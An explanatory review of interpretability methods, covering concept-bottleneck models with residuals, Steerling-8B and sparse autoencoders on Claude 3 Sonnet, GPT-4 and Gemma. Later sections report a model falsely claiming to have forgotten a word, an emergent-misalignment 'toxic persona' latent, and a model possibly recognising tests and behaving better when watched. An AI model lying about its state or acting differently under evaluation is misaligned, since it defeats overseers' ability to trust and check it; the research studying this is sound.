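The four models with a residual are equally accurate when no block is changed, but they differ when one is. Without a penalty, replacing the superclass with a random one lowers accuracy by only one point, so the classifier gets almost all its information from r. With the mutual-information penalty, the same change lowers accuracy to 8%. A random superclass is right one time in 20, so a classifier that always predicted a class within the given superclass could score at most about 5%. The extra three points suggest that some leakage remains. When the residual is random instead, the model with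 this penalty scores 11%, the same as the model that has only concepts.

The linear methods failed here, and a small example shows how they can. If the two classes of one superclass have residuals (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and those of another have (0, 1) and (0, −1), the average residual is zero for both superclasses, so the residual r has no covariance with the superclass. Yet a one-layer classifier can identify the class from r alone. The covariance penalty may also have been weaker than necessary because, as written, it leaves out each pair in which a concept and a residual coordinate have the same index.

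The advantage was smaller on CUB, a dataset of 200 bird species with many labelled attributes. Giving the model the true concepts raised accuracy to 96% with either whitening or the mutual-information penalty. Giving it random concepts lowered accuracy to 60% with whitening and 19% with the penalty. A model can therefore improve when someone corrects its concepts, even if it still relies heavily on information outside those concepts.

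The penalty also reduced accuracy on knee X-rays from 72% to 67%, below the 69% of a model with no residual. On a version of CUB with noisy concept labels, it reduced accuracy from 76% to 73% and made the classifier rely more on concepts that were often wrong.

Zabounidis and colleagues also tested whether estimated mutual information predicts how well a model responds to true concepts. On CIFAR-100, with residuals of eight or more dimensions, estimated mutual information explained 79% to 88% of the variation in this response, while covariance explained at most 13%. The relationship was weaker on the other datasets and often absent for small residuals. They used CLUB to train one of the methods and to estimate mutual information for all of them, so the comparison is not entirely independent.

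*Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) argues against making the concepts and residual fully independent. It models them as jointly Gaussian, so correcting a concept also updates the residual. If both are standard Gaussians with a correlation of 0.5, raising the concept by 2 raises the expected residual by 1. With zero correlation, correcting the concept leaves the residual unchanged, even if the residual contains a related mistake. The paper therefore recommends a residual that depends on the concepts without repeating them. That seems right for correcting predictions, but the dependence makes it harder to tell how much of an answer came from the concepts.

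### A language model with a built-in split

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, applied a similar design to text. Their model, Steerling-8B, has about eight billion parameters and writes by filling in masked tokens in blocks. Before the final layer, it divides each activation vector into three parts:

h = k + u + ε

Here k is a weighted sum of directions for known concepts, u is a weighted sum of directions for concepts without labels, and ε is what remains. The known concepts come from a library of more than 33,000, which an automated system used to label passages in the training data.

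The final layer is linear, so the score for each possible token splits exactly into contributions from k, u and ε. Since ε is defined as the leftover, this would be true even if the concepts were meaningless. Madsen and colleagues therefore also measure how much of the score comes from concepts instead of ε. But this measure counts unlabelled concepts too, so it can be high even if the known concepts contribute little.

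To keep u from duplicating k, they penalise the covariance between the two, and argue that a linear measure suits a linear final layer. Low covariance helps separate the average contributions to a score, but it does not make the blocks independent, as the four-class example shows. So u could still contain a known concept in a form that the penalty misses. Replacing the known concepts with random ones, as Zabounidis and colleagues did, would test this more directly than measuring the covariance.

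They also claim that the design avoids superposition, because each concept has its own learned direction. But models of this size usually have only a few thousand dimensions, so 33,000 directions can't all be perpendicular. Interference also appeared in the output when subtracting the direction for "academic and commercial publishing" made unrelated tokens such as "breakpoints" more likely, so they changed the method to suppress only the tokens that the concept normally promotes.

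Madsen and colleagues report that the concept module adds a small, fixed penalty to how performance scales with compute, and that larger models score better on their interpretability measures. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark score of similar-sized open models that had used 2 to 16 times as much compute. This is good evidence that a large model can perform well with such a split, though the covariance measure can't rule out nonlinear leakage at any model size.

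### Extra information inside the constrained part

A concept predictor trained jointly with the rest of the model can hide useful information in c. Steerling's training counters this by often replacing predicted concepts with the true labels, especially early on. Other designs penalize c itself. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) limits I(X;C), the total information the concepts carry about the input X. This limit is blunt because concepts must carry some information about the input to be useful.

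*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) penalises only the information that coordinate Zⱼ carries about the input X beyond the value of its concept Cⱼ, written I(Zⱼ;X|Cⱼ). Under the paper's assumptions about the distributions, this penalty reduces to the squared distance between the coordinate and a fixed target, such as +λ when a yes-or-no concept is present and −λ when it is absent.

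A small squared distance does not limit the information in c if the decoder can read c exactly. In the earlier example, the values 1.00 and 1.01 are both close to the target, but the difference between them still reveals whether the text mentions a dog. If c has Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, a difference of 0.01 carries only about 0.001 nats.

Hoagy Cunningham ran into the same problem while developing a proposal on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research. He wanted to compress a network's internal state with an autoencoder and constrain part of the code to match a "preferred representation" wherever people already know what the network must be representing. He hoped the autoencoder would extend this encoding to unlabelled cases.

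He tested the idea on random strings of 2n binary digits, which an autoencoder had to compress into n real numbers. An extra loss encouraged the n numbers to match the first n digits. The autoencoder did this, but it encoded the other n digits in small variations around the values that the loss favored.

To fix this, he trained eight autoencoders separately, froze their decoders, and trained a new encoder whose output went to a randomly chosen decoder in each batch. All eight decoders decoded the preferred digits the same way, so the new encoder quickly learned to send those. But each decoder used a different code for the hidden digits. If one interprets a small upward shift as 1 and another as 0, no single shift works for both. The new encoder mostly failed to send the hidden digits, and often did worse on them than always guessing 0.5.

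This also worked when the preferred values were available for fewer than one string in 50. But the digits were random and independent, so little pushed the autoencoders towards hiding them in the same way. Cunningham acknowledges that networks might learn the same encoding for information that people can't understand, and the method would then keep it. The VAEs that repeatedly learned the same mixed latents from Cars3D show that this can happen. The method also failed in several set-ups, for example when the encoders were too weak. The post reports results only for binary strings, though he planned to move on to images and eventually language models.

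### Whether the constrained part describes the original network

In Steerling and the concept-residual models, the split is part of the network that makes the prediction. The main test is therefore whether the prediction depends on c as claimed, since there is no separate network to describe. Cunningham's proposal is to describe an existing network with an autoencoder, which is harder because the autoencoder could compute a concept that the network never uses.

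One test is to replace the network's state with the reconstruction from c and r and see whether the output stays the same. This can detect lost information, but the decoder might be using only r. Another test is to change c, keep r fixed, decode, and let the network continue from the new state. If the output changes as predicted, the decoder uses c and the network responds to the change. But some combinations of c and r never occur in real data, and the network may respond to these in unusual ways.

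Passing both tests doesn't show that c is one of the network's own variables. In the Othello network, for example, linear probes recover "my piece" far better than "white". Suppose an autoencoder constrains c to encode the colour of one piece and uses r to store whose turn it is. If colour and turn are like independent fair coin tosses, I(c;r) is zero, and together they determine whether the piece is "mine". The decoder can therefore rebuild the state perfectly, and changing the colour in c would change the network's moves as expected.

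Every term in the objective is then optimal, even though the network represents ownership and the autoencoder computes colour from it. The constrained part gives a correct description, but in terms that a person chose. Finding out whether the network uses the same terms requires looking at how its own layers read the state, which the objective does not measure.

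## Sparse autoencoders, from a one-layer model to GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) splits a trained network's activation vectors into parts. It needs no labels, so researchers work out what each part means afterwards. Its code usually has many more dimensions than the activation vector, to make room for features in superposition.

### From an activation vector to a sparse code

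Researchers first run the network on a large body of text and save the activation vector h that one layer produces for each token. The SAE encodes h into D latents, where D is the dictionary size, and then decodes them. Latent i has encoder weights eᵢ, a bias cᵢ and a decoder direction dᵢ:

zᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · h + cᵢ)

ĥ = b + Σᵢ zᵢdᵢ

Here zᵢ is the latent's activation, b is a trained constant vector, and ĥ is the reconstruction. Training adjusts the weights, biases and directions to minimise the average of

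‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, called an L1 penalty, is the sum of the activations times a constant λ. Halving every activation and doubling the length of every direction would shrink this penalty without changing the reconstruction. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, prevent this by fixing the length of each direction at 1.

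A small example has width m = 2 and D = 4 latents, with λ = 0.2 and b = 0. The activation vector is h = (1.2, 1.6).

| Latent | Decoder direction | Encoder weights | Bias | Before the ReLU | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (1, −0.75) | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | (−1.33, 1) | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0 |
| 3 | (0.6, 0.8) | (3, 4) | −8.1 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 4 | (−0.6, −0.8) | (−0.6, −0.8) | −0.1 | −2.1 | 0 |

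Only latent 3 is active, so the reconstruction is 1.9 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.14, 1.52). The squared error is 0.01 and the penalty is 0.38, for a total loss of 0.39. Latents 1 and 2 could reconstruct h exactly with activations of 1.2 and 1.6, but the penalty, and so the total loss, would be 0.56. The loss is therefore lower when the SAE uses the single latent whose direction matches h's.

The encoder weights of latent 1 are perpendicular to the decoder direction of latent 3, so latent 1 doesn't respond to that feature. Bricken and colleagues found something similar in trained SAEs, where latents with similar decoder directions had encoder weights that pointed further apart. The encoder weights of latent 3 can't exclude both of its neighbours this way, because its direction lies between theirs. Instead, a large negative bias keeps latent 3 from activating on either neighbour at strength 2. The same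 bias also keeps it from activating on its own feature at strength 1, since 5 − 8.1 is negative.

Basis pursuit and other optimisation methods can recover codes that such an encoder misses. Bricken and colleagues tried several classic methods but preferred the SAE, partly because it scales easily to billions of activation vectors. They also worried that a stronger method might find features that the network cannot access. An SAE's encoder is about as powerful as one of the network's MLP layers, which makes this less likely.

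### Ways of keeping the code sparse

The L1 penalty makes activations too small. In the example, an activation of 2.0 would rebuild h exactly, but the loss would be 0.40 instead of 0.39. In general, if a feature has strength a and only one latent is active, with activation z, the loss (a − z)² + λz is lowest at z = a − λ/2. This bias, called shrinkage, grows with the penalty λ. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, believe that shrinkage significantly harms SAEs, however large the dictionary.

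A Gated SAE uses one encoder calculation, the gate, to determine whether a latent is active and another to estimate its strength, which counts only if the gate is open (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*). The L1 penalty applies only to the gate, so it doesn't pull the strength estimates down. The gate's yes-or-no output provides no useful gradient, so training adds a second reconstruction loss that uses the gate's value before it is converted to yes or no. This second reconstruction uses a frozen copy of the decoder so that the added loss doesn't change the real decoder.

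JumpReLU does this with a learned threshold for each latent. It sets values below the threshold to zero and leaves values above it unchanged, whereas a ReLU with a negative bias reduces every value it lets through by the size of the bias.

TopK drops the L1 penalty. It keeps the k largest activations for each token and sets the others to zero, so researchers choose the sparsity directly instead of searching for a value of λ that produces it. However, a token for a blank line then gets as many latents as a token in a dense technical sentence. BatchTopK sets a total for the whole batch, which lets some tokens use more latents than others.

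An example with two tokens and three latents shows the differences. Before any sparsity step, the encoder outputs 2.0, 0.9 and 0.3 for token A, and 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1 for token B.

| Method | Token A | Token B |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a bias of −0.5 | 1.5, 0.4, 0 | 0.1, 0, 0 |
| JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.5 | 2.0, 0.9, 0 | 0.6, 0, 0 |
| TopK, one latent per token | 2.0, 0, 0 | 0.6, 0, 0 |
| BatchTopK, one latent per token on average | 2.0, 0.9, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

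With BatchTopK, token B loses its only strong latent because token A has two stronger ones. A token's code would therefore depend on which other tokens are in the batch. To avoid this at inference, BatchTopK estimates a fixed threshold and applies it to each token separately.

None of these methods is best on every measure. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, report that BatchTopK reconstructs activations better than TopK. When BatchTopK was compared with JumpReLU on Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, the results were mixed on how well the model predicts text from the reconstructions. They also describe an experiment on synthetic data with 128 known features, in which TopK recovered 98.4% of the features with k = 20 but 23.4% with k = 50.

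A better score can come with less interpretable latents. Templeton and colleagues replaced the L1 penalty with one based on the tanh function, which levels off for large activations. This improved their numerical measures but made the latents harder to interpret, and they did not know why.

### Latents that never fire

Researchers call a latent dead if it outputs zero for every input. A dead latent's encoder gets no gradient from the reconstruction error, so the latent tends to stay at zero. Dead latents waste memory and computation, and leave the dictionary with fewer usable latents than its nominal size.

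Bricken and colleagues dealt with dead latents by resampling them. At four points early in training, they identified the latents that had not fired in the previous 12,500 steps. They then measured the loss on about 819,000 activation vectors and picked one for each dead latent, favouring vectors that the SAE reconstructed badly. The chosen vector, rescaled to length 1, became the latent's new decoder direction. The new encoder weights pointed the same way but were a fifth as long as those of a typical live latent, so the restarted latent fired weakly at first and disturbed the others less.

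This produced more useful latents than leaving the dead ones alone, though it caused sudden jumps in the loss. Some latents were nearly dead, firing on perhaps one token in ten million, and almost none of these were interpretable. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who replicated the study on another one-layer model, found no dead latents, but more than half of his latents fired very rarely. Almost all of these had nearly the same encoder weights, and he couldn't interpret the direction they shared.

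Dead latents were a worse problem in the largest dictionary that Templeton and colleagues trained. About 2% of latents were dead in their dictionary of one million, 35% in the one of four million, and 65% in the one of 34 million. The largest therefore had about 12 million working latents.

OpenAI's Leo Gao, Tom Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, used a different remedy for dead latents. They started each latent's encoder weights in the same direction as its decoder weights, and added a loss that gives dead latents a gradient again by training them to reconstruct what the live ones miss. In their largest SAE, with 16 million latents, only 7% were dead.

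### A layer of 512 neurons

Before turning to SAEs, Bricken and colleagues tried to train networks with interpretable neurons. They made activations so sparse that only one neuron could fire at a time, which rules out superposition, but the neurons were still polysemantic.

Bricken and colleagues explain this with a single neuron and four equally common contexts, A to D, each followed by its own token. If the neuron fires only for A, the network predicts A's token perfectly but must guess among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or 0.82 nats. If the neuron is polysemantic and fires for both A and B, the network always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is lower, at ln 2, or 0.69 nats. They add that later work on more realistic tasks did not reproduce the equal losses that Jermyn and colleagues had found for monosemantic and polysemantic toy networks.

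They therefore left the network unchanged and decomposed its activations. They trained a one-layer transformer, with 512 MLP neurons, on 100 billion tokens. They then trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents, each on about 8 billion activation vectors. Most of their analysis concerns an SAE with 4,096 latents.

One latent responds to Arabic script. Arabic makes up 0.13% of tokens in the training text but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active. Their share rises to 98% where the latent is strongly active and falls to 25% where it is barely active. The latent is inactive on some Arabic tokens, including a common prefix meaning "the", but another latent is active on the prefix in those places.

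No single neuron responds specifically to Arabic script, as the latent does. The neuron most correlated with the latent responds to a mixture of non-English languages. An SAE trained on a second transformer with a different random seed also had a latent for Arabic script, and the two latents' activations had a correlation of 0.91. This is good evidence that the latent is not an accident of one training run, although both transformers were trained on the same text.

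Bricken and colleagues chose this latent because Arabic script is easy to detect automatically. To judge typical latents, one of them scored 162 randomly selected latents and neurons on a scale from 0 to 14, without knowing which were which. He looked at weak as well as strong activations, because a polysemantic neuron can seem monosemantic when its strongest examples all concern one thing. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons. The difference is large, but it depends on one person's judgement.

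They also replaced the MLP's activations with the reconstruction ĥ and measured how well the network still predicted text. The increase in loss was 21% of the increase from setting the activations to zero, so they say the SAE recovered 79% of the MLP's contribution. For example, if setting the activations to zero raised the loss from 3 to 4, the reconstruction would raise it to 3.21. The largest SAE, with 131,072 latents instead of 4,096, recovered 94.5%. These percentages make the SAEs look better than they are, because a network with its MLP activations set to zero is an especially poor baseline.

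Hoagy Cunningham, who proposed the preferred-representation method, worked on SAEs at about the same time. His paper with Huben and colleagues, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2024), first appeared in 2023. Bricken and colleagues describe the experiments on a six-layer model that led to this paper. One SAE latent in that model detected dollar signs in LaTeX, a language for typesetting mathematics. The latents also scored substantially higher than neurons on automated measures of interpretability, both in an MLP and in the residual stream. These results made it less likely that the method worked only because a one-layer model is so simple.

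### Labelling latents automatically

Nobody can read examples for millions of latents, so researchers have a language model write the labels. Bricken and colleagues gave Claude 49 text excerpts for each latent, with the latent's activations. Ten excerpts had the strongest activations, 24 came from weaker activation levels, five were random, and ten showed the most strongly activating tokens in other contexts. Claude then wrote a short explanation of what activates the latent.

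In the next step, which tests the explanation, Claude is given the explanation and new text without the true activations, and predicts how active the latent will be on each token. The score is the rank correlation between the predicted and true activations over 540 tokens. A label such as "Arabic script" scores well if the latent is most active on the tokens where Claude predicts the highest activations.

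Claude can also use an explanation of a latent or neuron to judge whether that latent or neuron makes a given token more likely. Claude was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for random guessing. These results are harder to explain away than the activation scores, because the SAE is trained without information about how the network uses its activations.

Templeton and colleagues added a simpler test in which Claude 3 Opus rated, from 0 to 3, how well a latent's label fit the text that activated it. Strong activations nearly always matched the labels of the four latents they tested first, but weaker ones matched less well. For example, a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge also activated weakly on other landmarks. This may mean the label is too narrow, that the SAE has learned the direction imperfectly, or that other features interfere with the latent.

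This rating measures specificity, which is how often the concept is present when the latent fires, but not sensitivity, which is how often the latent fires when the concept is present. Templeton and colleagues found sensitivity hard to measure because it requires an unbiased sample of text about the concept. As a basic check, they gave the model the opening sentence of Wikipedia's article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, and the Golden Gate latent was the most active each time.

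Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that a label can fit its own latent well and still fit many unrelated latents. A reader would learn very little from a label such as "words in formal English text". They recommend testing labels on examples that nearly match but should not activate the latent.

Templeton and colleagues tested one latent in this way by hand and found that "errors in code" described it better than "typos". It fired on a misspelled variable name in a Python program but not on the same typo in ordinary English, and it also fired on other mistakes in code, such as dividing by zero.

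### Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4

According to Shu and colleagues, Anthropic and OpenAI were the first to apply SAEs to their own commercial models. Templeton and colleagues decomposed the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's medium-sized model at the time. The residual stream is narrower than an MLP's hidden layer, so training an SAE on it takes less compute. A feature that several earlier layers build together can also appear there as one direction.

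Scaling Monosemanticity trained SAEs on activations from Claude 3 Sonnet, with about one million, four million and 34 million latents and an L1 penalty. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. The remaining variance, up to about a third of the total, can't be interpreted by looking at the active latents.

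Many latents responded to the same idea in different forms. The Golden Gate Bridge latent fired on pictures of the bridge, even though the SAE had learned only from text. Another latent fired on the names of functions that add numbers. It also fired when a function did no addition itself but called another function that did, so it was not just detecting a plus sign.

For 82% of the latents checked in the smallest dictionary, no neuron in an earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the latent, so these latents were not simply copies of earlier neurons. In a random sample of 100 latents and 100 neurons, Claude's explanations also predicted activations better on average for the latents than for the neurons.

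In its study of GPT-4, OpenAI used TopK instead of an L1 penalty and trained a 16-million-latent SAE on 40 billion tokens. Shu and colleagues mention one latent from this work that responds to statements that people have flaws, such as a remark that somebody's father wasn't perfect.

Leo Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with this SAE's reconstructions and expressed the resulting drop in performance as lost training compute. GPT-4 then predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. This gives a better sense of the loss than a percentage based on deleting a layer, since a tenfold difference in training compute is large for a language model. The part of the activations that the SAE misses clearly matters for the model's predictions, even if the latents it finds are easy to interpret.

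### Steering a latent to test its label

A label based on activating text describes when a latent fires, but not how the network uses it. Steering tests this use by setting the latent to a chosen value and letting the network continue. If the label is right, the output should change in a way that fits the label.

Replacing h with an edited reconstruction would also remove everything the SAE had failed to reconstruct, so some of the effect might come from that loss. The usual solution is to add only the change:

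h′ = h + Σᵢ (zᵢ′ − zᵢ)dᵢ

In the four-latent example, setting latent 1 to 3 gives h′ = (1.2, 1.6) + 3 × (1, 0) = (4.2, 1.6). An edited reconstruction would give (4.14, 1.52), which still has the original reconstruction error of (0.06, 0.08).

When Templeton and colleagues set the Golden Gate Bridge latent to ten times its highest normal value, Claude began to claim that it was the bridge. They ran more precise tests with other latents. When they set the addition latent to five times its maximum and asked for the output of a program that multiplied 1 by 2, Claude replied that the function returned a sum and that the answer was 3. Setting the error latent to three times its maximum made Claude invent an error message for correct code, while setting it to a large negative value made Claude predict the output that faulty code would have given without the bug.

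In another experiment, on dishonesty, a user asked Claude to forget a word, and Claude claimed that it had, although the word was still in its context. A latent for internal conflict was active just before this answer. When this latent was set to twice its maximum value, Claude gave the word and explained that it couldn't forget it. Raising a latent for openness and honesty also produced an accurate answer.

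These tests are strong evidence that the directions affect the output in ways that match their labels, but weaker evidence about how the model normally works, because an activation never reaches ten times its usual maximum in ordinary use. Smaller edits can also mislead. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a counterexample by Makelov and colleagues, in which a direction combines two components. One varies with a concept but has no effect on the output, while the other can change the output but is normally inactive. Editing along the combined direction passes the concept's signal to the second component, which changes the answer through a route that the network did not use before the edit.

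Removing a latent can also make it look unused when the network normally uses it. If the network stores a property in two places, removing one latent may change nothing. Lamsiyah and colleagues suggest comparing each edit with others of the same size, using values that occur naturally, and checking whether unrelated behaviour changes.

### Related methods and use in laboratories

A transcoder uses a sparse code like an SAE, but it is trained to predict an MLP's output from its input, so its latents describe what the layer computes instead of what one vector contains. A crosscoder uses one set of latents to reconstruct activations at several layers. This helps when a network spreads one feature over many layers, because an SAE trained on a single layer may capture only part of it. Researchers can also train a crosscoder on two versions of a model to find which latents the versions share.

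Templeton and colleagues hoped that SAEs could detect when further training makes a model more likely to misbehave. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) tried this on versions of GPT-4o that gave harmful answers on many topics after training on bad advice in narrow areas. The researchers compared latent activations before and after this training and found a latent associated with a toxic persona. Raising its activation in the original model produced harmful answers, and lowering it in the retrained models reduced them.

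Anthropic used SAEs in a similar way in the safety report for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025). Its researchers looked for latents that had become more active during training and found some related to fake or suspicious content. Such latents might help the model recognise a test, so the researchers suppressed them to see whether the model would behave worse. In some cases it did, which a test of behaviour alone could have missed.

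Uses outside the large laboratories are more varied. One search system in Lamsiyah and colleagues' October 2026 survey of 138 studies improves retrieval across languages by removing language-related latents from its text representations. Other researchers strengthen such latents to control which language a model writes in. Whether to remove or strengthen a latent therefore depends on the task, even if its label is equally accurate in both cases.

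## What changes as the dictionary grows

Researchers choose the dictionary size D before training an SAE. A larger dictionary can represent more features and usually reconstructs activations better, but its latents can become less reliable indicators of the concepts they are labeled with.

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 200 SAEs of seven designs on eight measures. The SAEs had about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents and were trained on middle layers of two language models, Gemma-2-2B and the much smaller Pythia-160M. On Gemma, larger SAEs of every design generally did better on two measures. The model predicted text better from their reconstructions, and automatically written labels were better at predicting which texts activate a latent.

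Other measures, including absorption, got worse. Absorption occurs when a latent for a general concept fails to fire on some examples of that concept. It increased with dictionary size in every design, though only slightly in Matryoshka SAEs, which train several nested dictionaries at once.

Another test starts with a classifier that has learned to use gender as a clue to profession. The experimenters delete a fixed number of latents linked to gender and check whether the classifier improves at recognising professions. Larger dictionaries did worse on this test in most designs. A fixed number of latents is a smaller share of a larger dictionary, but the decline remained when Karvonen and colleagues varied the number they deleted. The absorption result is firmer evidence, because a later audit found this deletion test unreliable.

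The SAEs were all trained on the same 500 million tokens, so the larger ones used more computation but had more weights to fit from the same data. Longer training might therefore help them more. Larger dictionaries can also capture known properties better. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment on board-game models in which SAEs with 8,192 latents captured the state of the board better than SAEs with 4,096, although the usual measures that don't use labels showed no difference.

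Reconstruction and sparsity alone aren't enough to determine the right dictionary size. An SAE with a separate latent for every possible activation vector would explain nothing, even though it would reconstruct perfectly with one active latent per token.

### When one latent becomes several

Bricken and colleagues found that a single latent in a small dictionary often corresponds to several narrower latents in a larger one, and they called this feature splitting. For example, *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes an SAE on Gemma-2-2B with one latent for tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another for those starting with a capital "L".

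They detected such splits by training a classifier on the single most useful latent for a letter, then on the best two, and so on. If adding a latent raised the classifier's F1 score (which combines precision and recall) by more than 0.03, they counted that latent as part of a split. This kind of splitting needn't be a problem, because both latents are easy to find and the distinction between them is real.

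But splitting can lower the training loss even when there is no finer distinction to find. Shi and colleagues describe a test by Makelov and colleagues, who drew points from two round clouds in 100 dimensions, so the data had only two features. A randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 latents had a lower loss than the best dictionary of two, for sparsity penalties up to about 7. In GPT-2 small, Makelov and colleagues also found that a yes-or-no property about the position of names in a sentence was spread over at least ten latents, each active on a small set of prompts with no obvious theme.

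Finding narrower latents in a larger dictionary doesn't show that the network makes the same distinctions. Showing that it does would take a further test, such as changing each latent separately and checking whether the effects differ.

### Why a general latent stops firing

Absorption occurs when one feature implies another. For example, every token that spells "short" starts with S, so "starts with S" is the parent feature and "short" is the child.

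A small construction, which Shi and colleagues take from the work of Chanin and colleagues, shows why training favours absorption. Let the parent and child have perpendicular directions w₁ and w₂ of length 1, and let each have strength 1 when present. The activation vector is then 0, w₁ or w₁ + w₂. An SAE with two latents and no biases has these encoder weights and decoder directions, where δ is a number from 0 to 1:

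e₁ = w₁ − δw₂, e₂ = w₂

d₁ = w₁, d₂ = w₂ + δw₁

When only the parent is present, latent 1 has activation 1 and latent 2 has activation 0, so the reconstruction is w₁. When both are present, the activations are 1 − δ and 1, and the reconstruction is

(1 − δ)w₁ + (w₂ + δw₁) = w₁ + w₂

The reconstruction is therefore exact for every δ. If the parent occurs alone with probability p₁₀ and with the child with probability p₁₁, the average sum of activations is

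p₁₁(2 − δ) + p₁₀

This falls as δ rises. With p₁₁ = 0.2 and p₁₀ = 0.3, it goes from 0.7 to 0.5:

| Input | Probability | Activations at δ = 0 | Activations at δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither feature | 0.5 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Parent only | 0.3 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Parent and child | 0.2 | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Average sum | | 0.7 | 0.5 |

At δ = 1, latent 1 fires for the parent only when the child is absent. Latent 2 has absorbed the parent's direction and supplies it whenever the child is present.

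The construction lets d₂ grow longer than 1, which isn't possible in many SAEs. If its length is fixed at 1, latent 2 needs a larger activation, but the average sum of activations still falls from 0.7 to about 0.58. TopK SAEs don't penalize this sum, but their training also favors absorption. If k = 1, the absorbed version reconstructs every input exactly, while the version with separate features can't do so when an input contains both.

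The construction doesn't prove that absorption gives the lowest possible loss, but Chanin and colleagues saw absorption emerge in training, even without superposition. They trained an SAE with four latents on data containing four perpendicular features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature (the child) could occur only with another (the parent), the SAE absorbed the parent into the child's latent and still recovered the other two features perfectly.

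The main example from a real model is a latent in Gemma-2-2B that detects tokens starting with S with an F1 score of 0.81. It doesn't fire on "short", although a linear probe can still detect the first letter there. A latent for the word "short" fires instead. This latent is only about a fifth as aligned with the probe direction as the main latent, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount along that direction.

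They then tested whether Gemma uses this contribution to name the word's first letter. Setting the "short" latent to zero reduced the score for S, relative to the average for the other letters, by more than 6. No other latent had an effect above 0.5. After they removed the probe direction from the "short" latent, setting the latent to zero no longer had a significant effect. The "short" latent therefore contained the missing part of "starts with S".

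Across the open SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, the average absorption rate reached about 35% of the tokens that a probe classified correctly. It was higher in wider and sparser SAEs. A plausible reason is that a wider dictionary has more latents for specific words, and each can absorb the features that its word implies.

The rate is probably an underestimate, because Chanin and colleagues counted only cases where the main latents were completely inactive and one other latent clearly dominated. But it covers only spelling, where each letter has thousands of possible child concepts. Concepts with fewer children may be affected less. The metric also stops working after layer 17, by which point Gemma has moved the spelling information to a later token.

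Absorption is easy to miss because a latent's strongest examples can all fit its label. It matters most when someone wants to detect every instance of a behaviour. For example, a latent for deception might not activate on a particular kind of deception because a more specific latent has absorbed it.

### What happens with too few latents

A smaller dictionary creates a different problem. Shi and colleagues summarise later work by Chanin and others on hedging, in which an SAE with too few latents merges correlated features.

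The parent and child from the previous example show why. Suppose there is only one latent, with no sparsity penalty or bias. If its direction is w₁, it reconstructs the parent perfectly but always misses the child, for an average squared error of 0.2. A direction proportional to w₁ + aw₂ gives an average error of

(0.3a² + 0.2(1 − a)²)/(1 + a²)

This is lowest at a = 0.5, where it equals 0.1. The best single latent is therefore a mixture with half as much of the child as of the parent. It reconstructs neither kind of input exactly, but it halves the average error.

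On the same data, a dictionary with one latent shows hedging and a dictionary with two shows absorption. The reconstruction term causes hedging and the preference for sparsity causes absorption, so changing the dictionary's size can replace one problem with the other.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that SAEs also mix correlated features when too few latents are active, and concluded that many common SAEs use too low an L0. But a merged latent might be correct in a particular case, because the network itself may store two correlated features along one direction. An SAE that reproduces this describes the network accurately, even if a person would list the features separately.

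### The error that remains

A larger dictionary also leaves less of the activation vector unexplained, but with diminishing returns. Engels and colleagues measured this for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. Shi and colleagues give their fitted formula for the fraction of variance unexplained:

0.186 + 2.708 × D^(−0.317)

| Dictionary size | Variance unexplained, from the formula |
|---|---|
| 16,384 | 31% |
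| 131,072 | 25% |
| 1,048,576 | 22% |
| 16,777,216 | 20% |
| No limit | 19% |

The error above 19% halves each time the dictionary grows about ninefold. Going from 16,384 latents to a million removes about nine percentage points of error, while a further sixteenfold increase removes only two. The 19% floor comes from extrapolating the fitted curve beyond the sizes that Engels and colleagues measured, so it may not be a real limit.

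If the floor is real, one explanation is that activations contain a dense component that no small set of directions can describe. An SAE would need many active latents on every token to represent it, which sparsity discourages. Leo Gao and colleagues, who also needed a constant term to fit their results, suggested that some of the activation has no structure for an SAE to learn. They tested SAEs on Gaussian noise, where error fell only as D^(−0.04), compared with D^(−0.26) on GPT-2 small. Doubling the dictionary therefore reduces the error by about 3% on noise and 16% on real activations. The error from a noisy component would look almost like a floor at any practical dictionary size.

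The SAE itself may also cause some of the error, by shrinking activations or leaving latents dead. Curved features, such as a circle for the days of the week, can need many latents to approximate, but this alone doesn't imply a floor on the error, because adding latents can keep improving the approximation. The bounds on interference between features don't imply a floor either, because they concern linear readouts of feature strengths, not the reconstruction of activation vectors.

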